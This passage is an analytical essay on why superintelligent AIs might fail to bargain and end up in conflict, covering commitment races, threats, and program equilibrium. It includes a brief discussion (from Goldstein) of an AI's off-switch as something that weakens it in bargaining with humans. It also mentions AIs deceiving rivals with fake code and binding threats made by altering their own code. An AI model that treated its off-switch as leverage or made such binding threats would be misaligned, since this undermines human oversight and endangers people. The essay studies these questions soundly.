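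Initial ownership also affects whether parties agree. The Ohio State notes include a version of the standard case in which each party starts with half of the object. Whoever reports the higher value buys the other half for a third of that value. The object now always goes to the party that values it more. Neither party knows in advance whether it will buy or sell, so the temptations to exaggerate and to understate cancel out. Figueroa (2026) finds in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that the cost of getting everyone to take part can also fall when one side owns several different assets that can partly replace each other. The people who decide what AIs initially own may therefore affect how often the AIs fail to agree, even if the AIs are far better negotiators than those people.

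### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's second explanation applies even when neither side has secrets. Suppose $100 is at stake this year and another $100 next year, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. War still costs each side $20. A is growing fast, so its chance of winning will rise from 20% this year to 80% next year. B does better to attack now, because it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 20 = $140. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most $100 this year and nothing next year, when a war would be worth nothing to B (0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0) and A will therefore be able to demand everything.

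Both would prefer a deal that gives B all of this year's money and $60 of next year's. B would get $160 instead of $140, and A would get $40 instead of the $20 it can expect from a war. But B knows that A will have no reason to hand over the $60 next year, so they fight even though they understand each other perfectly. Fearon thinks that fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

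More intelligence would only help A and B see their predicament more clearly. They need a way for A to bind itself or to give up some of its future strength. European powers used to do something like the second when a state that had gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains. AIs might have better options. A could rewrite its own code so that it will keep its side of the bargain, or A and B could build a new AI together and give it enough power to carry out the treaty. Either way, B has to be able to check that A has done it.

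*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's account to conflict between humans and AIs with roughly human-level power. Goldstein expects large shifts in power because AI systems gain abilities with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and may learn to improve themselves. Some bargains would also shift power. An AI that agrees to have an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and humans become weaker if they allow the AI to improve itself.

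Not all of Goldstein's reasons for expecting war would carry over to two superintelligences. One is that people may refuse to believe an AI could beat them, an error that better reasoners would avoid. But two AIs could easily grow at different speeds, and the slower one would then be in B's position. Gradual growth is less dangerous than a sudden breakthrough, because it gives the parties time to adjust their bargain.

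### What reading each other's code can fix

Optimists can reply that an AI, unlike a state, is a program that another AI could read. Game theorists have studied this idea as program equilibrium. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. The two soldiers at the mountain pass could each submit this one: "If the other program is identical to mine, stay; otherwise flee." If both do, both stay and get 2 each. A soldier who submits any other program gets at most 1, because his comrade flees. Cooperation is now an equilibrium in their game, which is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

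Testing whether two programs have identical code is fragile, because one extra space makes the test fail. In later designs, each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, or simulates the other. None of these designs requires an exotic theory of rational choice, because the programs can read each other's code.

Transparency could also help when one side has private information. If B could prove that it was tough, A could offer $41 to any B that did so and keep demanding $90 from the rest. A tough B would take the offer and a weak B would give in as before, so the war in the earlier example would not happen.

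Japan's war plan is a harder case, because revealing it would have made it less useful. An AI with a secret weapon might reveal it only if its rival's program were bound to grant the AI a larger share and not to use what the rival had learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that earlier research on mutually transparent programs had neglected private information, and their paper *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* adds conditional disclosure to the theory.

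All of this assumes each AI can be sure it is reading the right code. A rival could hand over a harmless program while a different one controls its weapons, or keep other versions of itself offline. A third party could host both programs and vouch for them, but then both AIs would have to trust the third party and let it control everything that matters. Greater intelligence helps with both detecting this kind of deception and carrying it out, and nobody knows which it helps more.

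Even perfect verification would not guarantee a deal. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni considers two AIs, Alice and Bob, who have no trouble with private information and can make fully credible conditional commitments. Bob could avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice has a reason to include a clause that demands more if Bob has read it, since someone who reads it first probably plans to adapt. Bob could instead submit a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but then Alice has a reason to demand more from programs that back down.

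Suppose that Alice and Bob are dividing $100 and that each gets $30 if their demands clash. If Bob looks at Alice's program first, it demands $65 and he is left with $35. If he commits to demanding $60 without looking, he gets $60 when her program gives way and $30 when it doesn't. Committing blindly is better for him if he thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that it will give way. Alice can reason the same way, and if both demand $60, each gets $30. This incentive not to look also drives commitment races.

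Better forecasting would help if Bob had enough evidence to forecast from. DiGiovanni doubts that he would, because most of Alice's past decisions will have involved smaller stakes, and her view of other agents will have changed since she made them. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that conflict is inevitable, or even that risking it is rational. If Bob were confident that Alice would insist on half whatever he did, he would do best to ask for the other half.

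## Refusing unfair offers, and whether capable agents would agree on what is unfair

Bob asks for more than half only because Alice might give way. If every AI responded to demands for more than a fair share in a way that left the asker no better off, Bob would have no reason to make one, and it would not matter who committed first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, has proposed a policy meant to have this effect. It is the most concrete answer optimists have to how superintelligences would avoid bargaining failures.

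In an Ultimatum game with $10, a responder who thinks $5 is fair could refuse every offer below $5. This discourages greed, but it leaves him with nothing when a proposer honestly believes that $6 is her fair share. Under Yudkowsky's more lenient policy, the responder always accepts an even split. When the proposer demands *d* dollars for herself and *d* is more than 5, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/*d*. On average she then gets slightly less than *d* × 5/*d* = $5, which is less than she would get by proposing an even split.

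If she demands $6, he accepts just under five times in six. He averages 5/6 × $4 = $3.33, and the two of them together lose $1.67 of the $10. The larger the demand, the more they lose:

| Proposer demands | Chance that the responder accepts | Proposer's average gain | Responder's average gain | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| $6 | just under 83% | just under $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
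| $7 | just under 71% | just under $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | just under 63% | just under $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | just under 56% | just under $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The responder bears almost the whole loss, but he still does better than if he refused outright, which would leave him with nothing and waste the full $10.

The chance of accepting must be just under 5/*d*, because at exactly 5/*d* the proposer would have no reason to demand less. In an explanation quoted in Scott Alexander's *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* (2024), Yudkowsky suggests subtracting a small amount from 5/6 for a demand of $6, twice that amount from 5/7 for a demand of $7, and so on. If the amount is one percentage point, the proposer averages $4.94 from demanding $6 and $4.64 from demanding $9. Yudkowsky says the aim is to limit the damage when people honestly disagree about what is fair, not to punish greed.

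He also thinks the policy removes the reason for commitment races. In a LessWrong discussion, he wrote that such races occur only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet an opponent that appears committed. A responder following his policy treats a demand for $6 the same whether the proposer just thought of it or bound herself to it last year, so she cannot raise her average payoff by committing earlier.

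Mikhail Samin (2024), in *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, recommends the same policy for threats and ultimatums in general. We can apply it to the game of Chicken described earlier, in which a driver who swerves alone gets −1, the other driver gets 1, and a crash gives each of them −10. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver an average of 0. If one driver throws out her steering wheel, the other swerves slightly less than ten times in eleven, so that she averages just below 0 and does no better than with the coin toss. The two then crash in about one such game in eleven. If a crash gave each driver −1,000, he would need to drive on in only about one such game in a thousand to have the same effect.

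### Settling for less than either side thinks fair

Yudkowsky (2013) had earlier described a way to handle such disagreements without dice, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two agents play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's code. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The first agent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, provided the second cooperates throughout, which would give the first 14 and the second 9. Nine is better than 8, but if the second agent's code accepts this offer, nobody who reads the code will offer anything better.

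Now suppose the first agent sincerely believes that 13 for itself and 11 for the other is fair. If the second agent agrees to this, it rewards a self-serving idea of fairness. Yudkowsky suggests that they settle on 11 for the first agent and 10 for the second. Each then gets less than it would have under the other's idea of fairness (12 for the first agent and 11 for the second), so neither profits from its own idea, but both still get more than 8.

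To find such a compromise, each agent lists deals, starting with the one it thinks fair. Each later deal is worse for both agents, and the agent making the list gives up more than the other. Yudkowsky's example begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Suppose A uses this list, with its own payoff first in each pair, and B's list starts at (96, 104) and goes down by 1 for A and 2 for B at each step. The two lists meet at (92, 96). If B had started from the greedier (94, 106), they would have met at (88, 94), so B would have ended up with 2 less by asking for more. If B had agreed with A from the start about what was fair, it would have got 100.

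Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments that the agents could waste less by giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. In the example, A would get 96 and B 100. Neither could gain by exaggerating its own claim, since its share would depend only on the other's opinion. Another commenter replied that A could then declare out of spite that B deserves only 50 without losing anything, and could also threaten to do so. In Yudkowsky's version, an agent that pushes the other's share down also lowers its own. The same commenter thought that the more two agents trusted each other's reasoning, the smaller they could make this penalty, and that in the limit they would arrive at Armstrong's solution.

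*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns the idea into a theorem. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. If every player always has some reply that keeps it in its own set, and the acceptable replies vary smoothly enough with what the others do, then at least one outcome is acceptable to everyone, and the players can choose the best such outcome. In one example, each of two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. That would give the favoured player 1.1 points and the other 0.8. Each player also insists that for every point it falls short of 1.1, the other must fall 0.1 short of 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives them about 0.77 each, compared with 1 each if both always cooperated and 0 each if neither ever did.

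DiGiovanni grants that agents who have agreed to use Yudkowsky's lists will avoid the worst conflicts, but doubts that they will always agree to use them. He imagines an aligned AI, Friendly, and a misaligned one, Clippy, which is confident that Friendly will back down rather than fight. Clippy expects Friendly to demand more once the lists make disagreement less harmful, so it refuses to use them. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but to check this promise, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the lists, which is much harder than verifying what a program will do.

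### Opponents who are not deterred

The policy keeps proposers from profiting at the responder's expense, which gives them a reason to ask for less, but it protects him from harm only if they act on that reason. Against a machine that always demands $9, Yudkowsky's responder averages $0.56, although he could have had $1 by always giving in. In the game of Chicken, he averages about −1.8 against a driver who never swerves, when he could have had −1.

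One commenter on Samin's post gave the example of a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards him. Any sensible driver swerves, because the boulder will keep rolling whatever his policy is. But if he swerves for boulders, other agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders, or to send one. Companies do something similar when they assign complaints to staff who have no authority to offer refunds. Samin's answer is to swerve for natural boulders but not for any that someone created to make people swerve. That rule may be right, but the driver then has to find out where each boulder came from, which a clever opponent will try to hide.

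A proposer may also not know which kind of responder it faces. Suppose some responders accept anything and the rest follow Yudkowsky's policy with a margin of one percentage point per extra dollar. A proposer who demands $9 gets all of it from the first kind and averages $4.64 from the second. Demanding $9 therefore beats asking for $5 if more than about 8% of responders accept anything. If the rest refused every unfair offer outright, more than 56% would have to accept anything before demanding $9 paid off. So in a mixed population, the policy deters unfair demands less than outright refusal does, because it sometimes accepts them to allow for honest disagreement about what is fair.

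A larger margin helps. With five points per extra dollar, demanding $9 is profitable only if at least 31% of responders accept anything, while the chance of accepting an honest demand for $6 drops only from about 82% to 78%. Yudkowsky set aside the complication of populations that include such responders in his explanation to Alexander, but in the comments on his 2013 post he wrote that the penalty for unfair demands has to be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make greed worthwhile.

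Real negotiations also have more than one round. If the responder judges each offer separately, the proposer can open by demanding $9 and propose an even split if he refuses. She then averages about 5/9 × $9 + 4/9 × $5 = $7.22, and he averages $2.78. He could refuse to consider any second offer, but then he would miss good deals with people who had an honest reason to improve their terms, such as a seller who learned that other buyers would pay less than she expected. Samin suggests that the responder turn down early offers, explain his policy, and randomize only when deciding whether to accept the proposer's best offer. A commenter replied that the responder often can't tell whether a better offer reflects new information or was planned from the start.

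In the Ultimatum game, $5 is an obvious candidate for a fair share. Fairness was harder to define in the case Alexander discussed, in which some Muslim voters in Michigan wanted to punish Kamala Harris for her party's support for Israel, although they expected Donald Trump to support Israel even more. Yudkowsky guessed that a fair concession would be for Harris to change her policy until she lost half as many other voters as she gained Muslim ones. He added that this measures everything by Harris's gains and losses and does not put the voters' gains on the same scale. A commenter on Samin's post feared that in negotiations with many issues at once, ideas of fairness could differ so much that the policy of refusing unfair offers would waste almost as much as never giving in.

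### Punishing an opponent's idea of fairness

Yudkowsky's responder sets a policy and expects the proposer to adapt to it. DiGiovanni asks why the proposer should be the one to adapt, when she has the same reason as Alice and Bob to make an irrevocable demand.

Martín Soto, who has worked on decision theory with the AI researcher Abram Demski, sharpened this objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky. An opponent could punish a responder for what he considers fair. Suppose she announces that she will demand $6 from anyone who thinks $4 is a fair share for a responder, and $9 from anyone who holds out for $5. If he holds out, he gets about $0.52 on average. If he changes his mind about fairness, he gets $4 for certain. Punishing him costs her little, because Yudkowsky's policy leaves a greedy proposer only slightly worse off than a fair one. With a margin of one percentage point per dollar, she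 loses 36 cents on average, so the threat is profitable if the chance that he will change his mind is at least a little more than one in four.

Soto thinks both sides face the same trade-off. An agent can try to shape its opponent's incentives, which works if the opponent adapts, or it can adapt to the opponent, which is better if the opponent will not adapt. The right choice depends on what the agent believed about other agents before it met this one.

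Yudkowsky expects smart agents to behave so that an opponent gains nothing from being the more sophisticated party, once both are above some minimum level. He denies that superintelligences would play a game in which each picks a level of sophistication and whoever picks the higher level gets $9. An agent that met an opponent foolish enough to play this way could refuse every offer below $9, whatever level the opponent chose.

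Soto accepted that a superintelligence could do this, and that most conceivably would, but he saw no reason to think it likely. The principle that nobody should profit from being more sophisticated is itself an idea of fairness, and an agent could reject it just as it could reject an even split. A young superintelligence would want to be stubborn if it believed that most others were simulating it and adapting to what they found, but when two stubborn agents meet, both lose.

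### Whether capable agents would reason alike

Most of these objections would lose their force if all sufficiently capable agents reasoned in the same way and knew it. They would share an idea of fairness, so they would have nothing to punish and little need to randomize. Yudkowsky's confidence comes from his work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice will cause. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents who can't read each other's code, this leads both to defect. Yudkowsky doubted that this was the best two perfectly rational beings could do if they knew all about each other, and he developed an alternative theory in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everyone who reasons as it does. He recommends being just as doubtful that superintelligences will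 be trapped in commitment races.

DiGiovanni replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is an unusually favourable case, because its symmetry makes mutual cooperation an obvious choice. Even there, one player could insist on a biased lottery, as one of the soldiers at the mountain pass did. When the parties' positions differ, several outcomes can look fair. Agents also cannot rely on knowing everything about each other if each has a reason to choose its program before looking at the other's.

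He has two further reasons for doubt. First, agents who accept the same theory can still follow different procedures. They may describe the situation differently, pay attention to different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts when the ideal calculation is too long. Two chess programs can have the same rules and goal and still choose different moves. An agent that reasons "if I choose the fair demand, so will the other" needs the other's reasoning to be very close to its own at the moment of decision, and accepting the same theory doesn't guarantee this.

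Second, competition selects for methods that work against the opponents an AI has met. Two AIs with different histories could therefore both have excellent records and still make incompatible demands when they first meet over something important. They also might not be near the limit of intelligence by then. An AI becomes dangerous when it has enough power to take part in a serious conflict, which may happen long before it has worked out an ideal way to bargain.

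One participant in the LessWrong discussion had seen something similar among people. He knew of groups who were trying hard to be rational, some of whom had studied this kind of theory, but who ended up punishing each other because they were coordinating on slightly different principles.

Evidence from AI models now supports both sides. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) describes asking models which decision theory is correct, a question on which human experts disagree. Two models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose functional decision theory, which belongs to the same family as Yudkowsky's alternative, in 100 out of 100 trials.

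The researchers then trained another model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each, two defectors got 0, and a defector who met a cooperator got 2 while the cooperator lost 1. The training reinforced each answer according to how much better it scored than the average of a group of answers from the same model. If a share *q* of the group cooperates, a cooperator averages *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points and a defector averages 2*q*. Defectors always average one point more, so the training kept strengthening defection, even though a group that only defects scores 0.

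After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On a separate set of 130 questions, 24 of its answers switched from the main academic rival to the causal theory, and only 2 switched the other way. The researchers chose a very simple setting in which the effect would be easy to find, and they doubt that companies train their models on exactly such games. But the experiment shows that the way developers score a model against its copies can change which theory it endorses, even in abstract discussion. That counts against the idea that capable systems will converge on one theory whatever their training. The unanimity of Fable and Sol is also less reassuring because agreement on a theory does not settle what counts as a fair share, and because the two models may have taken their answers from the same writings.

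There are still good reasons for hope. DiGiovanni does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. Some divisions also stand out to very different minds because they are symmetric, and evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetric fairness, as it did in most runs of Skyrms's model. But DiGiovanni worries that the range of possible minds is large. An AI with unusual values might care little about a war and a great deal about getting the whole prize, and would then be attracted to a gamble that most agents would reject.

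Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *The Commitment Races problem*, is also fairly optimistic. He points out that bullying works only if enough of the victims give in. Real agents, whether animals or AIs, usually start out with learned or inherited defences against exploitation. A bully who meets many such agents will waste resources in fights, and the others may unite against it. He expects societies of AIs to cooperate better than humans do. He still made commitment races one of his top priorities, because he was not confident that these pressures against bullying would be strong enough.

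Agents with different ideas of fairness might also learn to agree, as children do when they play the same game many times. But if an agent revises its idea of fairness whenever others reject its offers, they can manipulate it by rejecting offers strategically. Samin would let human children learn from each other this way, but he thinks an adult dealing with aliens should probably not revise their idea of fairness at all, and certainly not towards an unequal split. This protects the agent from manipulation, but it also means that two such agents who honestly disagree will never come to agree.

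### Tasks that get harder as everyone gets cleverer

Much of the optimism comes from the thought that a superintelligence will solve problems that look impossible to humans, including bargaining. One example is the forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), which proposes that civilisations commit to retaliating against anyone who carries out a threat. A paperclip maximiser would then gain only by threatening civilisations that had made no such commitment. The post acknowledges that this solution is still incomplete, because whoever commits before seeing the other side's commitment seems to gain too much, and both sides can do that at once.

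Soto thinks the general expectation holds for only some tasks. Beating a human at the board game Go and turning the solar system into computers each have a fixed difficulty, so a sufficiently intelligent AI will manage them. Beating a copy of itself at Go doesn't get easier as the AI improves, because the copy improves too. Soto argues that making sure bargaining ends efficiently is more like playing against a copy. As all the parties become more intelligent, they get better at coordinating, but also at tricking each other out of a slightly larger share.

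Soto, in *All of Martín Soto's Comments + Replies*, later described a similar race among people. If AI made everyone smarter at the same rate, they would become better both at setting up ways to coordinate and at subverting them for their own benefit. Whether people as a whole ended up better off would depend on which ability grew faster. An optimist about superintelligence can assume that the ability to coordinate will far outpace the ability to subvert, but this doesn't follow from the fact that superintelligences can do astonishing things.

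The comparison with Go makes the prospects for bargaining look somewhat worse than they are. One player's win at Go is the other's loss, so the players have no common interest in finding better methods. Bargainers do, because both would welcome a reliable way to read each other's code, and each would put some of its intelligence into creating one. The comparison is fair when it comes to sharing the gains, since they disagree about how to do that.

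Soto mentions an exception that would help the optimist. If Go had a winning strategy that a program in our universe could carry out, there would be a limit to how hard the game could get. Noughts and crosses has such a limit, since two competent players always draw and a superintelligence could not beat either of them. Yudkowsky in effect claims that bargaining has one too, because he expects extra sophistication to gain nothing once both parties have reached a certain minimum. If he is right, every superintelligence can reach the point where difficulty stops growing. But a noughts and crosses player who knows the right strategy cannot lose whatever the opponent does, whereas a stubborn opponent can still leave Yudkowsky's responder with 52 cents.

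### Whether a general solution exists

Nobody has yet derived Yudkowsky's policy from a theory of rational choice. He acknowledged this to Alexander, saying that his analysis relied on theorems that someone should be able to prove one day but that nobody yet has the concepts to prove. He added that the conventional theory also relies on an unproved step when it assumes that the other player has already settled on an equilibrium. His policy may therefore be no worse founded than its rivals, but it is a proposal with attractive properties, and we can't expect every competent reasoner to arrive at it.

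Wei Dai devised updateless decision theory, in which an agent keeps to the plan its earlier beliefs would have favoured. He is less confident than Yudkowsky that commitment races have a good solution, even in theory. In the LessWrong discussion, he wrote that he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others seemed to have got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one particular game, but Dai did not know how to extend that reasoning to other games, even informally. He found it just as plausible that the solution is for everyone to try to win the race as cleverly as they can, or to combine racing and trading in some messy way.

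Dai objected to the impression that theorists roughly know what an AI should do and only have to make the AI do it. Yudkowsky replied that he definitely agreed there was "some basic structural issue here which I don't know how to resolve". He had meant to describe properties a solution would need, which were enough to rule out some proposals he thought naive, and did not claim to have derived the solution.

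Kokotajlo went further than Dai and suggested that there may be no simple rule to find. In a world full of different agents who can learn about each other and make binding commitments, he thought, any algorithm simple enough to count as a decision theory might do worse than the messy judgement of many humans. He still expected the best superintelligences to do far better than either. Dai doubted that AIs would do that well if they learned to bargain from people. He noted that many people give in even to empty threats, and that governments often negotiate with terrorists. Kokotajlo answered that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, but kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Two rival superintelligences might have no stronger authority above them to provide that protection.

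## Commitments made before the thinking is done

Premise 4 is that the AI will find the best way to bargain before anyone does anything irreversible. Even if the problem Dai couldn't solve has a solution, a superintelligence may find the solution too late. A bargainer can gain by doing something irreversible early, while it still has a lot of thinking to do.

### How binding oneself wins a bargain

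The economist Thomas Schelling explained where this gain comes from in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows he would go higher, so she holds out. The buyer then makes a public, enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would now rather go without the house than pay more, so the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale. She can get a higher price only by paying the third party to cancel the bet, so the buyer should bet with someone she can't easily reach.

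Schelling concluded that intelligence and skill in debate are not always advantages in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea as a graduate student and then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. His essay on the idea became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) credits the book with a fundamental influence on game theory.

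Schelling also imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. If everyone there knows what everyone else would accept, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. But if people have to bargain by letter, a buyer may bind himself to pay at most $16,000 before learning that the seller has already bound herself to take at least $19,000. There is then no sale, although both would have preferred a sale at any price in between.

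In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit extended the idea from single offers to a person's whole character. He called someone who always carries out his threats, even at his own expense, a threat-fulfiller. In one story, such a man is stranded on a desert island with another castaway and enslaves him by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The slave frees himself by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to threats, so that threatening him is pointless. Parfit remarks that the slave-owner was foolish for not announcing beforehand that he would ignore any such change. Later the owner forgets that his former slave has changed and threatens him over a coconut. The man refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thought the man had been rational to become a threat-ignorer but not to refuse the coconut.

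### How a commitment race works

Kokotajlo generalised the problem in 2019 in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considered agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Unless they have a reputation to protect, such agents give in to credible threats, because by then fighting would leave them worse off. Kokotajlo calls them cowards for this, and bullies because they threaten others whenever the others will probably give in.

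When two of these agents bargain, each will adapt to any commitment it learns the other has made. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, and wants the other to learn of its commitment in time to adapt. More thinking would lead to a better commitment, but it also gives the other agent time to commit first. So both stop thinking sooner than they would if they could agree to wait.

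Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player can take three quarters of a pot of money and leave the rest for the other, or pass, which doubles the pot. If the pot starts at $4, the first player can take $3 at once. If she passes and the second player takes his share, she gets $2. If she expects him to do that, she should take the $3, although after two passes even the smaller share would be $4.

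In a commitment race, being "first" depends mainly on how much each party knows about the other's commitment when it makes its own, and little on who commits earlier. Suppose Schelling's buyer signs his letter on Monday, the seller signs hers on Tuesday, and both letters arrive on Thursday. The buyer gains nothing by signing a day earlier, because the seller doesn't know about his letter when she signs hers. But if she had correctly predicted on Sunday what he would write, she would have been in the weaker position before he wrote it.

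An AI can also learn about a rival's commitment just by thinking. If it reasons carefully about what the rival will demand, it may work out the answer and be tempted to adapt to it, so it has a reason to commit before then. Thinking faster doesn't solve this, because a faster thinker also works out the rival's demand sooner.

Kokotajlo thought AIs might be more prone to disastrous commitments than people are, because people find it hard to bind themselves, but he did not claim that such commitments are the default outcome. He gave the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. An AI might be able to make such a threat binding by altering its own code. It might also be harder to retaliate against than a human bully.

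A commitment only influences others if they believe it, and AIs may struggle to make theirs believable. Center on Long-Term Risk describes a possible future in which early AIs are superhuman in other ways but too opaque to make credible commitments, and only their successors, redesigned for transparency, can do so. That delay would leave more time to think before making commitments. But an AI that overestimated its credibility might still bind itself, and could then end up in a fight over a commitment that never had a chance of winning concessions.

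### Careful agents who still collide

Haste is not the only danger. Consider a version of Chicken with these payoffs, A's first:

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| A dares | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A has to commit without knowing what B will do, and thinks B will swerve with probability *q*. Daring is worth 8*q* on average, and swerving is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 2, so daring is better whenever *q* is above 0.4. If A thinks B is equally likely to swerve or dare, daring is worth 4 and swerving 3.5, so A dares. If B believes the same about A, B dares too, and each gets 0 when each would have got 5 if both had swerved.

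Each agent was right to dare given what it believed, and each had taken into account a 50% chance of a crash. But their beliefs were inaccurate, because both agents were certain to dare. A would have realised this if it had known that B reasoned exactly as A did. But A may have no good evidence about how B reasons, and it has a reason not to look for any before it commits.

A worse crash makes daring less attractive. If both agents lost 20 when they collided, A would dare only if it was more than 88% sure that B would swerve.

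### What updatelessness repairs

Some optimists reply that a superintelligence would not need to commit early, because it could be updateless, like an agent that uses Dai's decision theory, and follow the plan that was best according to its earlier beliefs. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads she asks the agent for $100, and on tails she gives it $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. If the coin lands heads, an ordinary agent keeps its money because it expects to gain nothing by paying. An updateless agent pays, even if it never promised to, because paying was part of the best policy before the toss.

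An updateless agent that meets a committed opponent can ask what it would have been best to plan before it knew about the commitment. It seems to get the benefits of an early commitment without having to make one. Kokotajlo is warier because becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. When he first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he later wrote that he was glad he couldn't actually commit to it.

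His worry applies most clearly to an agent whose earlier beliefs left something out. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, considers a game of Chicken between an agent called Alice and an opponent who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. Alice gets −10 from a crash, −1 if she alone swerves, and 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves. An updateless Alice always dares, because the opponent will predict this and swerve, which gives her 0. If her policy were to swerve whenever the opponent dares, the opponent would dare and she would get −1.

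Now suppose some opponents are "crazy" and dare whatever Alice's policy is, a possibility that had never occurred to her. A closed-mindedly updateless Alice sticks to her plan when she meets one, and crashes. An open-mindedly updateless Alice reconsiders. She estimates the probability she should have given this possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. She swerves if it is above one in ten. At one in two, for example, always daring would have been worth −5 on average, so she swerves and gets −1. At one in twenty, always daring would have been worth −0.5, so she keeps to her plan.

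Open-mindedness lets an agent correct commitments it made while overlooking something, but it also lets others exploit the agent. A normal opponent who knows that Alice is open-minded can dare on purpose to make her think of crazy opponents. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas a stubborn Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that when an agent's awareness can grow, no policy can always be both the best by its revised beliefs and immune to this kind of exploitation. They think the agent should follow its revised beliefs and accept that others will sometimes exploit it.

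But even open-minded agents can collide, as DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). An updateless agent avoids acting on information that would weaken its bargaining position, and this includes the other side's demand. Two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands face the same game of Chicken as above, where each chooses based on a guess. Open-mindedness doesn't help them if both believe 0.5, because they had already considered every possibility. They might also start from different beliefs, and could then disagree about which policy would have been best beforehand.

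### Why a promise to back down can backfire

An agent could try to avoid a crash by daring with an escape clause: "If the other dares too, I will swerve." If B does this, the payoffs in the table give it 8 if A swerves and 2 if A dares. If A is equally likely to do either, B averages 5, compared with 4 for daring without the clause.

But as DiGiovanni argued in the case of Alice and Bob, others have a reason to demand more from a program that backs down. Here, if A can read the clause, it can dare without risking a crash and collect 8. If the clause raises the chance that A dares from 50% to *x*, B's average falls to 8 − 6*x*. When *x* is above two thirds, this is less than 4, and B would have done better without the clause. So an agent might reasonably leave the clause out even though it would prevent a crash.

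### Taking time to think

An agent that wants to finish thinking might refuse to look at what others have committed to. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that a driver in Chicken can put on a blindfold. Throwing out a steering wheel has no effect on an opponent who can't see it, so if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to do it. Schelling had noticed a similar advantage in being known to be unreachable, since a message that never arrives can't deter anyone. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is a kind of commitment, because the driver has decided to act on what he already believes. A blindfold removes the need to hurry, but two blindfolded drivers who each hold a belief of 0.5 still crash.

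Kokotajlo has suggested that an AI could postpone thinking about what particular opponents are likely to do until it has studied bargaining in general and adopted a method with good properties. This could work well if the AI recognises the danger before it has learned too much. If a rival doesn't wait, the AI also needs the patience to ignore a commitment the rival has already made.

AIs could also make their commitments flexible. Two AIs could commit to settling the facts later by a procedure they both accept, and then applying a particular bargaining solution. Gaps in their knowledge of the world would then do less harm. But they would still have to choose the solution now, and they might choose different ones, like the AIs in Kokotajlo's example that went to war over the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. An agent could add exceptions for cases it hasn't thought of. But choosing the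 exceptions also takes thought, and an agent that realises some opponents will threaten it whatever it does may be tempted to make an exception for them.

An agent that can bind itself also has good reason to be careful, because it could not break a commitment that turned out to be a disaster, as people usually can. Kokotajlo agrees that this is a reason to wait, but he thinks a race still makes agents commit earlier than would be best for all of them. He also considered the objection that an AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for other silly arguments and so be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hoped this was true but did not want to count on it.

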